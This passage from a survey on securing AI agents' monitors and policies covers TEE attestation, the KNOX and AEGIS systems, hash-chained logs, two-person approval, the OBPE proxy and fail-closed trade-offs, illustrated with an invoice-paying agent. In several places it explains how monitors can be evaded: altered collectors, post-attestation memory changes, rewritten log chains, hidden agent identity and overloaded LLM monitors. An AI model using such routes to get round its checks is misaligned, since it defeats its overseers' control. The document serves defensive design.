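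*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies attestation to agents that strangers use over the internet. A developer may claim that a safety filter checks the agent's replies when no filter is running. In the paper's system, the filter and a wrapper program run inside a TEE on Amazon's cloud. For each request *x* and reply *r*, the TEE signs the wrapper's measurement together with *H*(*x*, *r*), so a user can verify, without seeing the developer's prompts, that this program handled this exchange.

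The researchers then simulated tampering. They changed a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, and each time the measurement failed to match. Verification also caught all 100 altered signed documents and all 100 altered replies. Running inside the TEE made the filter and the agent 25 to 38% slower, and signing added about a tenth of a second. The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one, mainly because the TEE has to hold the filter's whole runtime in memory.

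One of the two filters, Llama Guard 3, caught 54% of unsafe content in their test, so a user could have valid proof that the filter ran and still receive a harmful reply. The developer can also search for inputs that the filter wrongly passes, since its code has to be public. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) attaches the same condition to trusted computing in general. Trusted computing assures users that a program ran as written only if the program was constructed correctly. If the company had approved a compromised release of LiteLLM for its gateway, the measurement would still have matched.

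### KNOX and the policy for one task

The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, where authorities can observe AI systems before release. Developers want to keep their model weights secret, and regulators need better evidence than the developer's own report. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a sandbox built to meet both needs using trusted execution environments (TEEs). An Intel processor protects a virtual machine that contains a planner, an executor and a monitor, and an NVIDIA graphics processor runs the models under similar protection. The sandbox's security does not depend on trusting the host's operating system or hypervisor.

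For each task, the planner writes a policy before the executor reads any outside material. The policy has an ordered list of expected tool calls, *T*, and a set of rules, Γ, which cover the applicable regulations, the permitted system calls and the conditions for stopping. KNOX then signs the policy together with the inputs that produced it:

σ = Sign(*H*(*p*, *C*, *R*, *T*, Γ))

Here *p* is the user's prompt, *C* lists the system calls each tool needs, and *R* contains the regulations. The signing key exists only inside the TEE. If somebody later substitutes a looser policy, its hash will not match the signed hash. For the invoice agent, the signature would tie a policy to the instruction to pay one particular invoice, so nobody could reuse a policy from a larger payment. The signature doesn't establish that the planner wrote a sensible policy.

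The monitor allows a tool call only if its hash equals that of the next call in *T*, so the tool, the arguments and the position must all match. Duddu and his co-authors tested three executor models on simulated tools whose output contained planted instructions. The monitor blocked every unauthorised call and allowed every expected one. An exact comparison should produce this result, so the test mainly confirms that the code works.

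Such exact matching would work poorly for the invoice agent, because the planner cannot list a payment's amount before anyone has read the invoice. Duddu and colleagues accept that the monitor will block some harmless actions. In a regulatory test, the share of blocked actions is useful to the regulator.

A language model judges whether disclosures comply with privacy law. It blocked all unlawful disclosures by two of the three executors and 81.8% of those by the third, but it also blocked 4 to 10% of lawful disclosures.

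A tool's own code can make system calls that the monitor never receives. In a 100-case test, the monitor alone prevented 74% of violations, and adding kernel filters chosen for each task raised this to 100%. However, the hardware's attestation quote covers the kernel as it started and does not show that KNOX installed the filters for a particular task, so a regulator cannot use the quote to confirm that the filters were working. Duddu and colleagues propose recording the filters in a measurement register but have not yet done so.

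KNOX adds little delay. A hardware quote takes about 4 milliseconds, and all the checks together added at most 0.42% to the running time. These figures exclude the overhead of the TEE itself, which Duddu and colleagues estimate at below 7% from earlier benchmarks. Jin, Duan and colleagues measured a far higher overhead on different hardware, so operators may want to measure it on their own systems. No test in the paper alters KNOX's monitor, so its resistance to tampering is inferred from the design and the hardware.

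### Changes after loading

A successful check is evidence that the machine started with approved software. If a library monkey-patches the evaluator an hour later, the registers still hold the values from start-up. Asking for a new quote every minute does not help, because each quote has a fresh nonce but the same measurement.

Jin, Duan and colleagues faced this problem because the developer's agent loads after the TEE has measured the filter. An agent that could run commands there might get around the filter, so they suggest accepting prompts but not code from the developer. The company can likewise keep anything that loads new code off the gateway. Regular restarts also remove changes that exist only in memory.

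*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that collects evidence while an agent runs on a high-performance computer shared by many research groups. It addresses the threat of an agent that has a legitimate user's credentials but follows an attacker's instructions. Each agent gets a signed profile of the files, network addresses, tools and data volumes its task requires, tied to its job number in the computer's scheduler.

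A collector on each machine uses eBPF programs in the kernel to observe six system calls, which cover opening, reading and writing files, connecting to and sending over the network, and starting programs. By default, it signs a bundle of evidence every second, containing the agent's accesses, its data totals and a hash of its process state. A central verifier compares the bundle with the profile and sends random challenges so that a collector cannot delay its reports. It also looks for patterns across agents, such as one agent writing a file that another reads soon afterwards. Depending on severity, AEGIS can slow the agent down, withdraw its access to files, or suspend or end its job.

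AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack in three trials each. Detection took half a second on average, because the researchers launched each attack midway through the one-second interval between checks. By then the agent had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes. The verifier used less than 0.055% of processor time. Shortening the interval to a tenth of a second cut detection time to 50 milliseconds and raised the load to 0.44%. The kernel probes added more overhead. In worst-case tests that repeated a single system call, opening files took 24% longer and reading them took 28% longer. AEGIS raised no false alarms, but the test included only 42 legitimate actions.

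Half a second is quick enough to stop an agent from copying a large dataset, but the invoice agent could complete a payment in that time. AEGIS also doesn't verify its own components. It attests to the agent's behaviour, and Li, Niu and colleagues assume that the kernel, the collector and the scheduler are intact. An altered collector could sign false bundles every second and answer each challenge on time. Measured boot on each machine would give the verifier evidence of the collector's state at start-up.

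### Logs outside the monitor's control

AEGIS and KNOX both keep hash-chained logs, in which each entry depends on the one before. In KNOX, if *m*ᵢ is the hash of entry *i* and *n*ᵢ its sequence number, the chain is:

*c*ᵢ = *H*(*c*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *n*ᵢ ‖ *m*ᵢ)

Changing, removing or reordering an entry changes every later value, including the last one, the head of the chain.

Someone who controls the whole log can get around this by altering an entry and recalculating everything after it, which produces a consistent new chain. Duddu and colleagues write that the head alone "proves nothing about who produced" the record. A copy of the head therefore has to be kept somewhere the monitor and its administrators cannot write to. KNOX includes it in a hardware quote for the regulator, and AEGIS keeps its log at the central verifier.

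The company's gateway could send the head to an auditor's server every minute. If an administrator later edited yesterday's entry for a $2,000 payment, the log would no longer match the head the auditor had stored. The administrator could still change, undetected, any entries added since the gateway last sent the head. A mismatch also shows only that something changed, so the auditor needs copies of the entries to see what they originally said.

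Chaining neither prevents nor detects false entries from an altered evaluator or monitor. Attestation helps if only approved code can use the signing key. KNOX creates its key inside the TEE at start-up and includes the public half in the hardware quote. If the monitor had been altered before start-up, its measurement would be different and the verifier would reject its log. This check doesn't protect against later changes in memory, because the altered monitor would still have the key.

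Sequence numbers reveal a deleted log entry, but not an action that never reached the monitor. Such an action goes unnoticed unless someone else expects a record of it. In KNOX, the verifier has the number of sub-agents the planner started, so it can detect a missing record. For the invoice agent, the finance department could compare the bank statement with the gateway's log every day.

If the monitor stops, nobody will notice unless it was due to report. Birkholz and colleagues describe a hardware watchdog, a timer that restarts a machine when fresh attestation results stop arriving. The auditor's server could likewise raise an alarm whenever a minute passes without a new log head, even at night when the agent makes no payments.

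### New parties to trust

An attestation quote is only as reliable as the hardware maker's keys and certificates. Someone with a stolen key could sign quotes for software that never ran. In the system built by Jin, Duan and colleagues, users also depend on the cloud provider to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys.

Physical access is another weakness. Duddu and colleagues exclude it from their threat model and cite recent attacks that extract secrets from TEEs by intercepting traffic to the memory chips. They say KNOX's guarantees would apply only after manufacturers have built defences. An administrator with access to the company's server room could attempt such an attack on the gateway. Side-channel attacks, such as those based on timing, do not require physical access. Duddu and colleagues say that an attacker who controls the host could use them to infer the model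 weights, the prompt or the structure of the policy, and that KNOX needs additional defences against them.

Whoever maintains the verifier's list of approved measurements can admit an altered evaluator by adding its hash. If the gateway's administrators also run the verifier, attestation offers little protection against them. The company could give the list to its security team and require two people to sign each new entry. It would also have to protect the payment service, which now holds the bank credentials and, if altered, could pay anyone.

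## Where the positions part: the tamperer's reach, the right to change policy and the response to a failed check

A company can combine isolation, signing and attestation, so their supporters disagree less than it may seem. They still differ over whether a tamperer can run code next to the monitor, over who may loosen a policy, and over what should happen when a check on the policy or the software fails.

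### Can the tamperer run code next to the monitor?

The positions differ on which attackers to expect. FORGE, *Agenra* and the default form of Microsoft's toolkit depend on the agent's process containing no hostile code, while Zou and colleagues want the enforcement layer moved outside that process.

*SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha, 2026), treats the model as an "untrusted code generator" and lists supply-chain attackers and insiders among five kinds of adversary. The LiteLLM compromise showed that malicious libraries do reach agent software, but the model in an invoice agent with only mail and payment tools has no way to run code.

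The same monitor can therefore be adequate in one deployment and useless in another. An operator can find out which case applies by listing all the code that the monitor's process loads and every account that can write to the monitor's files. If the list includes model-written code or libraries that nobody has vetted, the monitor needs to be isolated. Harmless probes from the agent's account, like the ones that Boundary-Bench runs, can then reveal gaps in the isolation, but they can't prove that there are none.

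The list should include the program that calls the evaluator. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, a newer part of its toolkit, defines eight points at which an agent's host program consults a policy. The host supplies all the session information the policy needs and carries out the verdict. Moving the evaluator to another machine would not remove the need to trust the host.

The answer can also change after deployment. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a hypothetical procurement agent whose permissions the organisation reviews only at the start. An attacker later compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can then approve payments without setting off an alert. Microsoft says its toolkit doesn't track credentials an agent keeps from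 one task to the next, so the agent's reach can grow within a single session. Operators should repeat the test whenever they add a tool, library or credential.

### Who may loosen a policy?

Hossain and Mahmud refuse any request made in conversation to change a limit, so the owner has to edit the file directly. Surapani and colleagues would let the agent request a change to permissions but require fresh approval from the owner, as they would for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Low-risk reads would go ahead with only a log entry.

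Approval by one owner is convenient, but it depends on that person understanding the request. Surapani and colleagues call approval prompts "an interface problem, not only a policy problem". The owner's account is also a single point of failure. According to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, only people with an Owner role can edit the central policy for Claude Code, and an audit log records who made each change and the old and new values. The procedure for saving a change doesn't include a second person, although the change applies to everyone in the organisation.

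Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone. NIST, the US standards institute, recommends a form called dual authorization, in which two authorised people must approve a command before it runs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) reproduces NIST's guidance, which presents the control as protection against insiders. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and tells organisations to weigh the risk of delay where safety requires an immediate response. The SL5 standard adds that private companies have limited means of vetting staff against sophisticated adversaries, which makes a second approver more valuable.

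Other designs let many parties change a policy, but only to make it stricter, as ActPlane does with rules that agents add. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), the user sets a fixed ceiling on an agent's authority. The agent's authority can vary under that ceiling, and the agent can delegate only within its own limits. The paper's guarantee assumes that the monitor can be changed only through a higher-authority route outside the agent's control. Somebody still has to control that route, so a ceiling reduces the number of changes that need review but doesn't determine who reviews them.

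Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *When Answering Is Administering*, work out how much a system can safely delegate. A system that doesn't record who wrote each rule can safely accept only changes that keep every forbidden action forbidden. Recording who wrote each rule also lets it safely allow each party to remove restrictions that are provably its own. They prove that no safe system with the same records can accept more. Their bounds correctly predicted whether the operator's restrictions survived in all thirteen permission designs they examined, across ten agent systems.

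### Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a limit on an agent's access that only the owner of the data can raise. Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE) is a proxy between an agent and the service it uses. It addresses the common case where an agent's login allows more than its job requires. For example, an agent asked to summarise one engineering project may have a login that can read many.

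OBPE applies two policies to each call. The owner policy, *S*, comes from whoever is responsible for the data and limits what any agent may do. The agent policy, *P*, covers one registered agent and can only further restrict what *S* allows. If no owner rule permits a call, OBPE denies it, even if *P* allows it.

A connector first translates the call into the actions, resources and fields used in the rules. The proxy then permits the call, denies it, or defers it until someone outside the agent decides. It can also narrow a permitted query before sending it, and remove records or hide fields in the reply before passing it to the model.

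When several restrictions apply, the strictest wins. A denial overrides a deferral, and a deferral overrides a permission. The lowest limit on the number of records applies, and a field reaches the agent only if both policies keep it. If Allowed(*S*, *P*) is the set of exchanges that the two policies permit together, then:

Allowed(*S*, *P*) ⊆ Allowed(*S*)

The service's own login controls limit what the policy can allow, because the service rejects any call that the login doesn't cover, even if the policy permits it.

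Suppose the finance department adopts version 12 as its owner policy, and the office that runs the invoice agent writes two narrower rules into the agent policy. The amount rule requires approval above $300. The new-supplier rule denies payments to suppliers added in the past 30 days. If *g* stands for a verdict and deny < defer < permit, the result is:

*g* = min(*g*_version 12, *g*_amount, *g*_supplier)

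| Payment | Version 12 | Amount rule | New-supplier rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 to an established supplier | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| $400 to an established supplier | Permit | Defer | Permit | Defer |
| $250 to a new supplier | Permit | Permit | Deny | Deny |
| $4,800 to an established supplier | Defer | Defer | Permit | Defer |

If somebody who can edit only the agent policy raised the amount rule to $2,000 and deleted the new-supplier rule, the bank would pay the $400 invoice and the new supplier's $250 invoice immediately. A $1,000 payment would still wait for approval, because version 12 requires approval above $500. Tampering with the narrower rules can restore only what finance allowed.

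Raising the limit in version 12 itself to $5,000 would be more serious. The amount rule, if intact, would still hold any payment over $300 from this agent, but an agent with no policy of its own could pay up to $5,000 without approval.

### What Millstone and colleagues proved and tested

Millstone and colleagues prove three results about how the policies combine. The order of the rules makes no difference. Once the owner policy permits a call, adding a restriction can never widen what the agent may do. The two policies together never allow more than the owner policy alone. The proofs depend on five conditions:

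- The platform identifies the calling agent, and every call and reply goes through the proxy.
- The policies, login and other inputs stay the same while one compares the results, and a call without the owner's permission fails.
- The connector combines filters so that all of them hold, or refuses the call.
- The proxy drops a field from an update only if the service then leaves the stored value unchanged, and it lowers or raises a number only in the direction that is known to be stricter.
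- The outside facts that the rules use are reliable, and an approval releases exactly the call that the approver reviewed.

The platform has to identify the agent because OBPE applies the full ceiling when it finds no agent policy. An agent that could hide its identity would escape its narrower rules.

The threat model excludes attackers who can modify the policies, malicious policy authors, and a compromised proxy or supply chain. The proofs therefore show that the person configuring an agent cannot use the agent policy to exceed the owner's ceiling, but they don't show that the ceiling is safe from tampering. The company would still need to sign version 12 and keep the proxy out of the agent's reach.

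The researchers tested the code separately from its effect on agents. One set of tests checked that the released proxy combines policies as the model requires, including that agent rules stay under the owner's ceiling. When they deliberately introduced faults, the tests caught every one that changed the proxy's behaviour.

The benchmark tested four models on 71 tasks in simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two business systems for tracking work. The full study had 3,621 trials. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or a forbidden change took effect. With six data-handling rules in the prompt, agents failed in 57.6% of trials. Adding OBPE reduced this to 0.2%. With each family of related tasks weighted equally, the estimated reduction was 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

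Task completion also fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, partly by design, since the policy was meant to deny or hold 12 of the 71 tasks. Completion without a security failure rose from 22.0% to 58.9%, according to the main judge, a language model. Only five tasks should have passed through unchanged, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how often OBPE would obstruct ordinary work.

In the remaining failures, agents inferred protected information. In four answers across all the OBPE trials, an agent worked out a protected email address from a visible name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, an agent learned about hidden addresses by counting how many records matched its searches.

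A fault in the simulated services also broke the condition on filters in 116 of the main trials. Leaving those trials out changed the estimated reduction only slightly, to 40.5 points. But the fault shows how easily a deployment could violate a condition of the proof even when the proxy works correctly.

None of the benchmark tasks tested who may loosen a policy. The prototype can hold a call but cannot release it after approval. Redpanda Data, the researchers' employer, has a production version with approvals, but the evaluation didn't cover it. Millstone and colleagues warn that tired approvers may agree to everything and recommend reviewing the policy when the number of requests rises.

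An experiment could compare approval by a single owner with approval by two reviewers, using a realistic series of policy changes, some harmful, and measuring how many harmful changes each arrangement let through and how long it delayed legitimate ones. No such results seem to exist for agent policies, so the case for two-person review rests on general security practice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 72 dealt with authority, and that almost no mechanisms withdrew permissions dynamically or let them lapse.

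For the invoice agent, the company could apply the AAM/5C model's two-signature rule to any increase in the ceiling and let the office add restrictions freely. The second approval would add little work, because the ceiling should rarely change.

### What should happen when a check fails?

Several proposals would stop the agent, or "fail closed", if the gateway cannot confirm that its policy is current or that its software is intact. *Faramesh* (2026) denies an action if the component that authorises actions crashes or times out, and delays or denies it if the connection is lost. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) refuses requests when it cannot reach the service that lists withdrawn permissions, because an attacker could otherwise cut the broker off from that service and keep using old certificates. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) calls failing closed the only acceptable default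 where regulation requires the guarantee.

Failing closed, however, lets attackers stop agents by disrupting the checks. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026), whose design relies on regular attestation, acknowledges that anyone who can keep the network down can halt every agent in the affected area. It proposes several routes to the attestation service as a remedy. Experiments in *From Shield to Target* (2026) show that attackers can also cause an outage by overloading monitors that use language models, and that this can stop other agents that share those monitors. Stopping a physical machine may itself be dangerous. The design in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) fails closed by default, but the paper warns that this could cause failures in time-critical work.

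A compromise is to continue for a limited time. EHV lets agents run until the time since the last successful attestation exceeds a fixed period, *E*:

*t* − *t*_last > *E* ⟹ deny every action

Claude Code's defaults give more weight to availability. If it cannot fetch the organisation's central settings at startup, it uses the copy from the last successful fetch, and if the machine has never fetched them, it generally continues without them. An administrator can make it exit when the fetch fails, but then an outage of Anthropic's server stops developers from starting it. Even a successful update may not take full effect everywhere. Anthropic notes that a session left open for weeks can lag behind a new policy. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that attackers can exploit a stale "allow" decision when a system checks permissions only at startup.

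The choice depends partly on cost. Let *D* be the cost of an hour's outage, *L* the loss from an hour of continuing during an attack, and *p* the probability that a failed check is due to an attack. Continuing is cheaper on average if:

*p* × *L* < *D*

Suppose an hour without supplier payments costs the company $50. Version 13 of the policy, which caps monthly totals, fails to arrive, and under version 12 an attacker could get fifty $400 payments through in an hour. Then *L* is $20,000, and continuing is cheaper only if fewer than 1 in 400 such failures are attacks. The past rate of attacks is a poor guide to *p*, because an attacker who knows the gateway will continue has a reason to cause the failure. A limit on how long the gateway can continue caps the loss.

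The right response also depends on what the failed check shows. If the policy's signature is valid but its metadata has expired, the policy is genuine and may only be out of date, so the gateway could reasonably continue for a short time. A gateway with no policy and no valid saved copy should deny every payment. If the attestation service can't be reached, the gateway's condition is unknown, and the gateway's ten-minute payment credential already limits how long it can continue. A measurement that doesn't match is evidence that the software has changed, so a grace period isn't justified.

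### Emergency access

Some systems make a narrow exception for actions that reduce danger. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, rejects ordinary missions with expired or invalid authorisation, but a separate policy can permit a few actions approved in advance, such as stopping, relieving dangerous force or calling for human help. For the invoice agent, the equivalent actions would be alerting finance or cancelling a scheduled payment.

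People may also need to override the controls in an emergency, so many organisations keep "break-glass" accounts with permanent high privileges. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025), which is about access to data rather than agents, argues that such accounts cause some of the incidents they are meant to fix, and cites a breach at Microsoft in which an attacker used a highly privileged account. It proposes emergency accounts with no standing permissions. Several people would have to approve temporary access, and using it would immediately alert the security team. This protects better against stolen accounts, but it could cause the delay that NIST warns about if the approvers are unavailable.

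The agent should not have access to the override. Otherwise, an attacker could cause an outage to get the agent switched to weaker controls. The invoice agent doesn't need an override of its own, because finance staff can pay an urgent supplier through the bank's website under the bank's usual controls.

The company could test these choices with drills that disconnect the policy server or the attestation service and measure how long recovery takes and what it costs. It would also need records of how often checks fail for reasons other than tampering. There seem to be no published figures for deployed agents on recovery, these false alarms or how often people use emergency overrides. Until there are, a company has to set its time limit from its own estimates of *D* and *L*.
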